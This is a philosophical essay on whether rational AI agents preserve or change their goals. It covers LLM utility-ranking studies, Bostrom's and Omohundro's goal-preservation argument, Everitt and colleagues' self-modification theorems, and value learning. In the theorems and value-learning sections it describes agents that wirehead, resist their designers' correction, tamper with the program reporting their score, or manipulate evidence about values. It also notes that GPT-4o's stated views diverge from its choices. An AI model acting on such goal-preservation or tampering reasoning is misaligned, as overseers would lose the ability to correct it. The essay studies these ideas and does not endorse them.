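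Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether such answers form a consistent ranking in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose the first option would be scored as indifferent.

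They then fitted a utility to every outcome. Because models do not always answer the same way, each utility has an average μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 per cent of the time. If the averages are equal, it should choose each option half the time.

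The more capable models were more consistent. Answering by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

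Some of the rankings were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They note that the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. Larger models also had more similar rankings, which the researchers tentatively attribute to overlapping training data.

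These results show that a consistent ranking can develop without anybody writing one. It is less clear what the models compute, because Mazeika and colleagues calculated the utilities themselves, and models could produce answers that fit those utilities in many different ways. A simple statistical tool could predict the utilities from activity inside the models, and it worked better in larger ones. This suggests that the models contain information about how good an outcome is, as measured by their choices, but not that they use this information when they act.

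### Are the preferences stable, and do they affect anything else?

How a researcher presents a question can change a model's answer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. Swapping the order of the options changed some models' answers, and relabelling them from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y" did so less often. Across eight versions of the scenario, some models' preference for the long-term option shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while other models' preference hardly changed. *Style over Story* (2025), which measured preferences about storytelling, used several kinds of instruction and shuffled its 200 options to guard against such effects.

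Shuffling and averaging remove the effect of order from the final ranking, but they also hide it. Suppose a model always chooses whichever of medicine and boatbuilding comes first. On average it will appear indifferent, though it never gave an indifferent answer. A model may also have more than one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this idea to choices about populations, radioactive half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas. If this is right, the single utility function is partly a product of the method, and a model is more like the jury in Wang's account of hard choices.

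A model may also answer a questionnaire consistently without wanting the outcomes it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the earlier kind of experiment on seven newer models, with outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking for each model and subject predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used to fit it. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which was high in that model's own ranking in one version and low in the other. Other language models judged the pairs of texts without knowing which outcome each text had been written for.

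The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, because text written after an explicit appeal to make an effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. Consequences also had some effect on their work. When the sponsor was going to fund something plainly harmful, it won only 40.5 per cent of the time against work with no stated consequence.

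This is good evidence that the rankings do not motivate models as a prize motivates a person, but it doesn't show that the rankings have no influence. A conscientious translator might prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. Zhou and Ackerman also mention earlier experiments in which models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused.

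### Whose ranking is it?

A ranking doesn't belong to the trainers, or to the people who wrote the training text, just because training produced it. The student's upbringing produced much of her ranking, and we don't say that her preferences belong to her parents. The trainers of GPT-4o presumably did not want it to value lives by nationality, so they did not choose that ranking.

Petersen offers a more useful test, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Whether a machine wants something depends on how many different ways it has of achieving it, wherever the goal came from. An ordinary paperclip machine bends wire when it has wire and power, and nobody thinks it wants paperclips. If it also looked for wire, protected its power supply, tried new designs and persuaded people to help, we would have good reason to say that it did. By this test, the models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment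 hardly wanted the outcomes they ranked highly, since they did not even write a better essay to get them. A future system might pass the test, but its ranking would still have come from training.

Wanting something in this sense doesn't require any thought about whether to want it. Suppose the student found that she always chose to help people from one country before people from another, although she sincerely believed their lives mattered equally. She could decide the pattern was a prejudice and try to get rid of it, or decide she had been wrong about what she believed. GPT-4o showed a similar mismatch between what it said and how it chose, but it was Mazeika and colleagues who noticed it.

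Developers can also revise a model's ranking of goals. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members' profiles were drawn from US census data. The model's political bias decreased, including on questions outside the training data. The model had a new ranking, but it had not compared the two rankings and judged the new one better.

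## Would a rational agent ever change its own utility function?

Mazeika and colleagues changed a language model's ranking of goals from outside. A more capable machine might be able to rewrite its own utility function, and would then have to decide whether to do so. Many writers on artificial intelligence expect it to keep its final goal. Their argument doesn't depend on what the machine is made of, so if the argument is sound, a perfectly rational biology student would not choose new final goals either.

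### The argument for goal preservation

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, described tendencies that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers counteract them. One is that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the reasoning, which we can set out in four steps:

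1. An agent decides what to do now by its present final goals.
2. Whether those goals are achieved depends partly on what the agent does later.
3. It will do more for them later if it still has them.
4. So it has a reason now to prevent changes to its final goals.

Suppose the student's only final end is to relieve suffering, and someone offers her a pill that would make her care only about wooden hulls. She would be happy in the boatyard afterwards, but she would relieve less suffering, so by her present standard she should refuse. The argument doesn't apply to instrumental ends. If she learned that nurses relieve more suffering than doctors do, she should give up medicine for nursing.

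Her reason to refuse the pill is itself instrumental, so other considerations can outweigh it. Omohundro discusses some exceptional systems that would want to modify their utility functions, and Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might do this on purpose:

- Other agents can see its goals. An agent that makes keeping its promises a final goal, and lets others verify this, can make deals that nobody would otherwise risk.
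- Other agents care what its goals are, and it has a reason to please or frustrate them.
- One of its final goals is about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
- Part of its utility function takes up a lot of memory and will almost never make a difference, so deleting that part saves resources.

In the first situation, an agent can change its goal drastically. Imagine a thief who threatens to burn down a paperclip factory unless the machine that runs it hands over its wire. If the machine has visibly rewritten its goal so that it puts refusing threats above making paperclips, the thief gains nothing by threatening it. The machine made this change to protect its paperclip production, but it would now let the factory burn rather than hand over the wire.

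Bostrom accepts that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, although she doesn't particularly like children now. He suggests that she may already want to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent, which includes the change in her goals. Either might be true of a particular parent, but if we always look for an earlier final end that the change served, we are making the same argument as the critic who insists that anyone who leaves medicine for a monastery had wanted a good life all along.

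### A model of agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step *t*, their agent takes an action *a*ₜ and then receives an observation *e*ₜ, so its history so far is *a*₁*e*₁*a*₂*e*₂… A policy π specifies the agent's next action after every possible history. A belief ρ assigns a nonzero probability to each observation after any history and action.

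A utility function *u* gives every history a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores it expects at each step, but weights each step by γ times the weight of the step before, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later scores count for less. With γ = 0.9, a score of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. The highest possible total for any γ is 1/(1 − γ).

To let the agent modify itself, Everitt and colleagues split each action into two parts. One part affects the world. The other selects the policy that will choose the agent's next action or, in a second version of the model, the utility function that it will have at the next step. An agent that always selects the policy or function it already has does not modify itself. (An agent can't have every conceivable policy on its menu. Policies that could each select any policy would outnumber themselves, so the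 agent selects from a list of names, which might be computer programs.)

In this model, an agent modifies itself only if it changes how it would respond to a given history. Learning does not count, because a policy already takes the whole history into account. A robot that stops using a corridor after slipping there twice is still following the same policy.

### Three ways to value the future

An agent that can change its utility function needs some way to compare futures in which it has different ones. Everitt and colleagues define three. In each, the value at step *t* of an action is the expected total of

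γ^(k−t) × U(history up to step *k*), for *k* = *t*, *t* + 1, *t* + 2 and so on

The three definitions differ in which utility function takes the place of U, and in how the agent predicts its own later actions:

| Agent | Scores each future step by | Predicts that its later actions will come from |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have by then | its present policy (a variant uses the later one) |
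| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy |
| Realistic | its present utility function | whatever policy it will have by then |

Suppose a machine gets one point for each paperclip. If it keeps this goal, it will make 10 paperclips. It could instead install a new goal that gives one point for each postage stamp, and it would then make 100 stamps and no paperclips. (Scores in the model can't exceed 1, so strictly we should divide these numbers by 100, but the comparisons stay the same.)

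| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 | switches |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | either |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | keeps its goal |

The hedonistic machine counts stamps as successes because it will do so once it has switched goals. The realistic machine foresees the same stamps but gives them no value, because it currently cares only about paperclips. The ignorant machine also cares only about paperclips, but it expects to go on making them whatever it writes into its program. It therefore sees no harm in switching, and might do so by accident.

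### What the theorems prove

The hedonistic machine can do even better than 100 stamps by installing a utility function that gives every history the highest score. Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent, and the first is that making this change at every step is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent. In their example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 with a command. After that, it has no reason to win games. At worst, it might care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, and it might be hard for people to stop it.

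The second theorem is that an ignorant agent assigns the same value to an action in the world whichever modification accompanies it. (For this result, the policies on its menu must respond only to what has happened in the world, not to earlier modifications.)

The third theorem is the one that supports Omohundro and Bostrom. If a realistic agent's first policy π₁ is optimal, every later policy πₜ that it gives itself will satisfy

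Q₁(*h*, πₜ(*h*)) = Q₁(*h*, π₁(*h*))

for every history *h* that it actually reaches. Here Q₁ is the value of an action after *h*, measured by the agent's original utility function. In other words, the new policy always chooses actions that are as good, by the original goal, as those the old policy would have chosen.

The proof works one step at a time. Suppose a successor would act less well than the agent's original policy after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, this lowers the successor's expected value now. The agent could keep its original policy, which has a higher expected value, so an optimal agent won't choose the successor. The same reasoning applies to whichever policy it does choose, and at every later step. A successor may still have absurd plans for situations that can't arise if the agent acts as it does, since those plans don't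 affect the successor's expected value.

Everitt and colleagues remark that realistic agents do well by their original goal almost by definition, because that goal is what they maximise. The theorem is useful to designers because it shows that they needn't add a penalty for self-modification. Such a penalty might also discourage harmless changes, such as a faster program.

The agent might still change its utility function. Suppose the paperclip machine has worked out the best plan for making paperclips. It could replace its goal with a function that scores 1 whenever it follows this plan and 0 otherwise, the same trick that makes any behaviour maximise something. It would then act exactly as before, so the theorem allows the change, but its new utility function would not refer to paperclips. Like Kate, the surgeon in Schmidtz's example, a realistic agent could therefore come to pursue a new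 end for its own sake, if the new end served the old one just as well.

The theorem also assumes that the agent is a perfect maximiser and knows how each available action would modify it, and that neither its utilities nor its observations depend on how it has modified itself. Each of Bostrom's exceptions breaks one of these assumptions or adds a limit that the model leaves out. The thief reacts to the machine's new goal, so the machine's observations depend on the change. An agent that wants to become compassionate has a utility function that refers to its own goals. An agent that deletes part of its utility function to save memory has limited resources, whereas the model places no limit on an agent's resources.

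The theorem also does not make realistic agents safe. The chess player would refuse to rewrite its own goal, because its later self would then play badly, but it might still tamper with the program that reports who has won. If its designers had given it the wrong goal, it would resist their attempts to correct the mistake. If they had made it try new things even when this lowered its expected score, it might also rewrite itself to stop doing so.

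### Hibbard's earlier proposition

Bill Hibbard had proved a similar result a few years earlier, for a different purpose. He wanted to prevent an agent from deluding itself by manipulating its observations, as a machine would if it taped a photograph of paperclips over its camera. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he proposed that the agent compute its utility from what it infers about the world rather than from what it sees. This raised the question of whether the agent might rewrite its utility function so that it wanted to delude itself.

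His Proposition 4 is that the agent will not modify itself if three conditions hold: the discount factor γ is constant, nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The proof is by contradiction. If switching to another policy were strictly better, that policy would have to do strictly better than the agent's own after at least one observation. But the agent's own policy by definition makes the best available choice after every observation, including the choice of what policy to follow next, so no policy can do better. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) restates the proposition and makes explicit that the agent needs enough resources to do the calculations.

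Hibbard's result depends largely on the condition that an agent changes its goal only for a strict improvement. The ignorant machine in the paperclip example values both options at 10, so under his rule it would keep its goal, even though it doesn't know that switching would stop it making paperclips. Everitt and colleagues point out that his statement holds for ignorant agents too, and that it shows only that one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged. Their theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties.

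Hibbard noticed that the proposition should not extend to an agent's model of the world. The agent can't use its present predictions to evaluate better ones, because they make the better ones look wrong. It has to check which model would have best predicted its history. He thought the agent should evaluate changes to its goals differently, by using its current goal to judge the future outcomes it expects from them. Petersen's regress argument relied on a similar contrast. Hibbard built the contrast into his framework without arguing for it, so his proposition can't be used against someone like Millgram, who thinks experience teaches people what is worth wanting.

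### Agents that make small mistakes

No real agent is a perfect maximiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied what happens in the same model when agents are slightly imperfect. Their most worrying result concerns what they call an ε-optimiser, an agent whose choice at the start costs it at most ε of the best total it could expect. If it can modify itself, its expected loss by step *t*, compared with following its original policy from then on, can be as large as

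min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

The reason is that the agent discounts the future. A loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, so an agent that tolerates losses of ε at the start may tolerate a loss of ε/γ^(t−1) at step *t*. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, which is a thousandth of the maximum total of 10, the possible loss grows about tenfold every 22 steps, from 0.01 at step 1 to roughly 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45. From step 67 it is 10, which is everything the agent could have achieved. An agent that could not modify itself and stayed within 0.01 of the best choice in every situation would never lose more than 0.01.

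Suppose the paperclip machine considers a successor that will make paperclips for 66 steps and then dismantle the factory. The machine discounts future steps, so it values the loss at less than 0.01, and a machine that makes small errors might not avoid it. Whether this matters depends on why the machine discounts. If its designers care very little about what happens from step 67 on, they have lost almost nothing. But Tětek and colleagues point out that designers may discount only because planning for the distant future takes too much computing, in which case the outcome would appall them.

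Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this model. Tětek and colleagues also considered perfect maximisers whose utility functions, beliefs or discount factors are slightly wrong. With γ = 0.9, an error of up to 0.01 in every utility score can reduce the agent's utility by at most 0.2, and an error of up to one percentage point in its probabilities can reduce it by at most about 1.65. Neither limit grows with time, because the agent never accepts a successor that looks worse by its almost correct standards.

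These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that no operator ever corrects it, and they do not claim that agents will typically do this badly. They also leave open whether an agent that knew how error-prone it was would be more reluctant to modify itself. Still, their result weakens the prediction that intelligent machines will keep their goals, since a machine could be very close to perfect and still lose its original goal. The result doesn't support the hope that machines will choose their goals, because the careless machine ends up with a bad successor by overlooking a drawback and has no reason to think the successor's goal is better.

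### Can a goal keep its meaning?

Totschnig calls the case for goal preservation the "finality argument". In a second version he describes, an agent could justify changing its final goal only by a higher goal, and a final goal has none above it. One objection is that people do change their final goals. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution and society have left us with a muddle of competing motives, so we never had a truly final goal to change, whereas engineers can program a machine properly. Totschnig thinks this is probably right about some people some of the time.

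Totschnig's main objection is that an agent's goal isn't separate from its understanding of the world. He takes an example from Petersen, in which a machine is supposed to make as many paperclips as possible. As it uses up the planet, it has to decide whether an object still counts as a paperclip with no paper left to hold and nobody left to use it. If the machine concludes that it doesn't, it will stop well before turning everything into bent wire. Petersen suggested that designers might avoid the question by specifying an alloy, a shape and a size. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on theories too. The definition of a metre, for instance, refers to the distance light travels in a vacuum in a given time, and physicists might find that they had misunderstood light.

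Suppose engineers in 1750 built a machine to remove phlogiston, a substance that chemists of the time believed burning things gave off, from the air. After a few decades of research, the machine discovers that phlogiston doesn't exist. It might conclude that its goal is meaningless and stop, or it might ask what its builders would have wanted if they had known about oxygen, and start clearing smoke. Its original goal gives it no reason to prefer either course, because that goal was formulated on the assumption that phlogiston exists.

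This problem can't arise in the model of Everitt and colleagues. Their utility function assigns a number to every possible sequence of actions and observations, so the agent never has to interpret a word. Hibbard's agents are more like the engineers' machine. A designer gives such an agent a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and the agent has to find something in its learned model of the world that matches it. Hibbard acknowledges that the agent may find no match, or several. His proposition protects the utility function once the agent has made the match, but doesn't determine which match it should make. Bostrom writes in a footnote that an agent whose basic concepts change might similarly have to translate its goal into the new ones.

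Totschnig goes too far when he claims that no goal can be completely definite. A program can maximise the number stored in a certain part of its memory without a theory of numbers or memory, because its instructions compare the stored values directly. Few people would want a powerful machine with that goal, though, since it could just write a large number there. His objection is convincing for goals about the world outside the machine, such as making paperclips or serving humanity.

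Defenders of the finality argument can reply that the machine is still pursuing the goal its designers gave it, under a new interpretation. Totschnig answers that if the machine works out for itself what the goal means, and nobody can predict the result, it is effectively deciding what its goal will be. The same disagreement arose over specification, when Richardson's critics objected that making an end definite only interprets it. Here too, the answer depends on how much the original goal settled. If the builders would all have agreed that they meant smoke, the machine has discovered what its goal was. But if they would have had no idea what to say, the machine has added something to its goal, and the old goal alone can't have determined what it added.

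### Would a more intelligent machine question its goal?

Totschnig considers another objection incontrovertible. He argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only because of some value or principle it serves, and that a goal without such a basis is "irrelevant and moot". It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. Those goals would depend on where values come from, but he argues that the machine would revise its original goal on each of the main theories, whether it found values in the world, its own reason, its evolution or its will.

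This argument needs a premise about motivation as well as one about understanding. The student might understand why devout people think gluttony is wrong and still enjoy a second helping. Similarly, a machine might know that nothing justifies making paperclips and still make them. Totschnig assumes that the machine would care whether its goal was justified. His opponents often assume that it would not, or that it would care only if its programmers had made it care.

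Bostrom can avoid the disagreement because he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He discusses a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and claims only that the man might be very good at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays. On this basis he defends his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is about which agents are possible, so one wise machine that gave up paperclips would not refute it.

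In 2021 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that warnings of disaster from AI cannot rely on this narrow meaning of "intelligence" throughout. The warnings typically combine the orthogonality thesis with the claim that machines may become so much more intelligent than people that we lose control of them. Müller and Cannon say that the orthogonality thesis needs only instrumental intelligence, which is Bostrom's sense, but that the claim about losing control needs general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. A machine intelligent enough to escape our control might also be able to question a goal such as making paperclips. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

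The mathematician Olle Häggström answered that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine that plans well can think about anything that bears on its goal, including ethics and the possibility of having a different goal. It can consider whether it ought to stop making paperclips, but it will judge the answer by how many paperclips would result, so this reflection does not lead it to give up its goal.

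Häggström seems right in his reply to the charge that the warnings change the meaning of a word. To outwit people, a machine would need to understand their values, but it wouldn't need to share them. However, he describes one way a machine could reflect on its goal, and Müller and Cannon could accept that such a machine is possible while doubting that every highly capable machine would be like it. To predict that capable machines will revise their goals, they would need evidence that the ability to plan and the disposition to revise develop together. The two go together to some extent in people, but we learned both in similar ways, and a machine's designers might train only one.

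A post on Uppsala University's Ethics Blog (2022) complains that Totschnig projects human ideas about ourselves onto future AI. The complaint is a little ironic, since Totschnig accuses his opponents of modelling future machines on today's programs, and they warn against modelling machines on people. All of them are extrapolating from the few kinds of agent we know. The theorems don't settle which comparison is better, because they describe agents that someone has defined rather than observed.

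### Imperfect agents and fixed goals

Dennis, a computer scientist replying to Totschnig, rejects the claim that a rational agent will never do anything that changes its goal. She observes that no agent can have a perfect model of the world, because such a model would have to be as complex as the world. An agent might therefore choose an action that it wrongly expects to leave its utility function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues excluded this possibility by assuming that the agent knows how its actions would modify it, and they named dropping that assumption as an important next step. The reassuring results about slightly mistaken beliefs don't answer her objection either, because the agents in those results may misjudge what they will observe but know exactly which policy they are selecting.

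Such an accident shows that a machine's goal can change, but not that the machine can choose its goal. If the student hit her head and woke up caring only about hulls, nobody would say she had decided against medicine.

Dennis also describes agents that might change their goals deliberately because they don't maximise expected utility. Some settle for an action that is good enough, since looking for the best one takes too long. Others prefer a safe option to a risky one with a higher average payoff. She thinks the finality argument begins to fail for such agents. Her view is more convincing for the first kind than for the second. A cautious paperclip machine would still judge every option by paperclips and has no obvious reason to become a stamp machine. But suppose a machine accepts any plan that makes at least 8 paperclips, and the first such plan it finds is to make 8 and then become a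 stamp machine. It can knowingly accept this plan without making a mistake by its own standard. The old goal permits the change but gives no reason in favour of it, so any reason for choosing stamps must come from somewhere else.

Dennis disagrees with Totschnig most clearly about autonomy. She thinks many people would call her machine with a hierarchy of utility functions autonomous, even though the highest function never changes. Totschnig would presumably object that somebody else had chosen that function. But many of us would also call a nurse autonomous if she had wanted to help people for as long as she could remember and had never seriously considered wanting anything else. The word "autonomous" covers both the nurse's independence in deciding how to help and the further ability to decide whether to help. Dennis is right that a machine with a fixed goal can have a great deal of independence,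 but it would still not be doing what the student is trying to do.

### The current goal as judge

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. The second condition is part of their definition of a realistic agent, so the theorem can't be a reason to accept it. The axioms of expected-utility theory don't require it either, because they constrain the student's preferences at one time without determining whether she should give any weight now to what she would want later.

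The student could therefore be consistent and still care somewhat whether her future self gets what it wants. She need not go as far as the hedonistic agent, which would take any pill that made it content. She might count her future wishes if they came from experience and ignore them if they came from a pill. In the model, however, both changes replace one utility function with another, and a realistic agent judges both by what they would lead it to do.

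Suppose a realistic agent's only final end is to relieve suffering, and she expects that a certain book would persuade her to care less about that and more about beauty. Oddly, it follows that she should refuse to read the book, however good its arguments are.

A defender of goal preservation can answer that most people also want ends that would survive good arguments. If the person considering the book wants this too, she may have a reason to read it. She is then one of Bostrom's exceptions, because one of her final goals is about her own goals, and the theorem no longer applies to her. But she still has a reason to protect that wish, and she can question it only by some other standard.

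The argument also gives very little guidance to someone who has no settled utility function. A student who can't yet compare medicine with boatbuilding has no ranking of them to preserve. Whichever she chooses, and whatever she comes to care about as a result, she will not have gone against an earlier preference.

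## What do models of changing preferences explain, and what do they take as given?

A realistic agent keeps its goals because it judges every change by the goals it already has. Other theorists have built models in which an agent's evaluations change in an orderly way. Each model holds something fixed, so even one that described how the biology student comes to prefer boats to medicine might not fully explain her choice or show how a machine could choose its goals. How much of her choice a model explains depends on what it holds fixed.

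### Learning which utility function is the right one

A machine could be unsure which utility function is the right one, much as it might be unsure about tomorrow's weather. This is the idea behind value learning. *Value learning*, an online summary, traces it to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, who proposed giving an agent "a pool of possible utility functions" and a rule that assigns each a probability, given what the agent has done and observed. Nick Bostrom adapted the proposal, and Petersen writes Bostrom's version as

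Û(*w*) = Σ Uᵢ(*w*) × P(ν(Uᵢ) | *w*)

Here *w* is a possible world, a complete way that things could turn out, and the sum runs over the candidate utility functions U₁, U₂, .... The value criterion, ν, is the test a candidate must meet to be the right one. P(ν(Uᵢ) | *w*) is the probability that Uᵢ meets the test if *w* is the actual world. The machine averages the candidates' scores, giving more weight to those more likely to be right.

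Suppose a machine has to book the student a summer placement, and its value criterion is to do what she would find most rewarding. It considers two candidates. U₁ fits someone who mainly wants to be useful, and U₂ fits someone who mainly wants to work with her hands:

| | Clinic | Boatyard | Probability at first | Probability later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | 10 | 4 | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| U₂ | 2 | 9 | 0.4 | 2/3 |

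At first the clinic scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 and the boatyard scores 6.0, so the machine would book the clinic. Then it learns that she spent a free Saturday in a joinery. It thinks the chance of that was 20 per cent if U₁ is right and 60 per cent if U₂ is. Multiplying these by the first probabilities gives 0.12 and 0.24, so U₂ is now twice as likely as U₁. The clinic's score falls to about 4.7, the boatyard's rises to about 7.3, and the machine books the boatyard. (This assumes that the placement itself reveals nothing more about which candidate is right, so the same weights apply to both.)

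Like the machine with Bostrom's envelope, this one has had the same goal all along, which is to do what the student would find most rewarding. Although anyone watching might think the machine's goal had changed, Bostrom writes, in a passage that Petersen quotes, that learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal".

Dewey's agent need not be as easy to corrupt as the hedonistic agent that switched from paperclips to stamps. The online post *Value learners and wireheading* explains that Dewey's agent scores each possible future using the probabilities that the candidates would have if that future came about. The agent could therefore gain from a future in which stamps were plentiful and also seemed to be the right goal. But the post points out that the rule for assigning probabilities determines what can change them. With a sensible rule, writing "stamps" into its own memory would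 not raise the probability that stamps were the right goal, because this is no evidence that they were.

A cleverer machine might tamper with the evidence instead, for example by asking the student a leading question. Armstrong (2015) observes in *Motivated Value Selection* that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values, which affect how willing it is to learn new ones and may give it a reason to manipulate the process. Armstrong claims that the problem can be fully solved for agents that assign probabilities to utility functions. A solution might begin with the machine recognising when an answer is no evidence. If the student would answer "boats" whichever candidate was right, a machine that knew this would leave its probabilities unchanged.

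Somebody still has to supply the rule and the value criterion. Petersen objects that this moves much of the original problem to specifying the criterion, which must be precise enough for a machine to apply. Better evidence would help the machine apply it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that machines could infer people's values from their other values as well as their behaviour. A machine that knew the student wanted to be useful and to work with her hands might guess that she would value making artificial limbs before she had thought of it. But the machine would have found an end for her without changing its own.

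### New information or new preferences?

The machine's new ranking of placements came from new information, and many changes in people's preferences do too. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, give the example of someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets until she learns that the left-hand one has won. Her new preference derives from this information and from her wish to win, which hasn't changed. They call a preference fundamental if no other preference underlies or justifies it, and ask whether fundamental preferences change as well.

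Standard decision theory easily explains the lottery ticket example. In Richard Jeffrey's model, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent has a utility for each possible world. The utility of anything less definite, such as taking a job at the boatyard, is the average utility of the worlds in which it happens, weighted by their probability. If the student hears that the yard may close, worlds in which she loses her job become more probable. The job's utility then falls, although her utilities for the worlds themselves never change.

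Information can also change a person in a way that this model does not capture. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who learns from a letter that someone she loves has died, and loses her taste for company. The letter changes what she wants without correcting any belief that her love of company depended on.

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that we can always explain behaviour without assuming that preferences change. On their account, people who gave up the shoulder pads of the 1980s would have wanted social distinction all along, and different clothes provide it in different years. A heroin addict has a constant demand for "euphoria", which past use makes harder to produce. The account of fashion is a useful warning against assuming that tastes have changed whenever behaviour has. The account of heroin is harder to believe, because the drug acts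 on the nervous system. If preferences are states of that system, as Strohmaier and Messerli assume, it would be surprising if heroin left all the fundamental ones unchanged.

A defender of fixed preferences could still posit a constant preference behind any change, even the move to a monastery. Franz Dietrich and Christian List object that this requires crediting people with far more beliefs and preferences than they plausibly have.

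### When a different property begins to matter

Dietrich and List's model allows preferences to shift without new information. As Strohmaier and Messerli present it, options have properties that could motivate a person, but only some of these properties motivate her at a given time. She has a weighing relation, which ranks sets of properties. To compare two options, she finds which of the properties that motivate her now each option has, and prefers the option whose set ranks higher.

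Suppose usefulness and handwork are the two properties that could motivate the student. Medicine is useful, boatbuilding is handwork, and accountancy, as she sees it, is neither. Her weighing relation ranks having both properties first, then usefulness alone, then handwork alone, then neither.

| What motivates her now | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| Both properties | Medicine, boatbuilding, accountancy |
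| Usefulness only | Medicine, then the other two equally |
| Handwork only | Boatbuilding, then the other two equally |
| Neither | All three equally |

If a summer among boats makes her stop thinking about usefulness, she will come to prefer boatbuilding to medicine without learning anything new about either, which seems true to life. Dietrich and List also use the model to explain framing effects, in which a new description of the same options changes people's choices.

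However, the weighing relation never changes. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of Paris, a student who can study medicine with a great professor or physics with a lot of mathematics. Suppose her weighing relation ranks every set of motivating properties that includes mathematics below the empty set. Then she can never prefer physics to medicine, whatever motivates her, so the model cannot describe her becoming an ardent mathematician. Strohmaier and Messerli know of no principle of rationality that forbids such a change, and they doubt that a law of psychology does. They conclude that the model doesn't explain fundamental change, because the weighing relation is itself a preference from which the others derive.

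The model also doesn't explain why usefulness stopped motivating the student. The same row of the table applies whether she decided after careful thought that she had only been trying to impress her brother or was too tired to think about anyone else.

### Fitting a new preference among the old ones

Some logicians model what else has to change when a preference changes, but not what caused the first change. Sven Ove Hansson's model, adapted from a theory of how people should revise their beliefs, covers gaining or losing a preference, discovering a new option and losing an old one.

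Suppose the student ranks medicine first, limb-making second and boatbuilding third. After a summer at the yard, she prefers boatbuilding to medicine. If she changed nothing else, her preferences would form a cycle. Three rankings without ties avoid this:

| New ranking | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|
| Boatbuilding, medicine, limb-making | 2 |
| Limb-making, boatbuilding, medicine | 2 |
| Boatbuilding, limb-making, medicine | 3 |

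Hansson's general rule is to stay as close as possible to the old preferences. If we measure closeness by counting reversed pairs, the rule excludes the last ranking but leaves the other two tied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which has a similar example about brands of mustard, suggests specifying which option moves. If the student came to like boatbuilding more, it goes to the top. If she came to like medicine less because she found that she hated hospitals, medicine goes to the bottom and limb-making becomes her first choice. So knowing that she now prefers boatbuilding to medicine isn't enough to work out which career she should choose.

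A program could apply this rule, although the rule contains no permanent ranking of careers. At each step, it minimises the distance from the student's current ranking, and a suitable series of experiences could lead her to any ranking. The model is therefore a simple example of a computable process that revises ends without using a fixed objective to choose among them.

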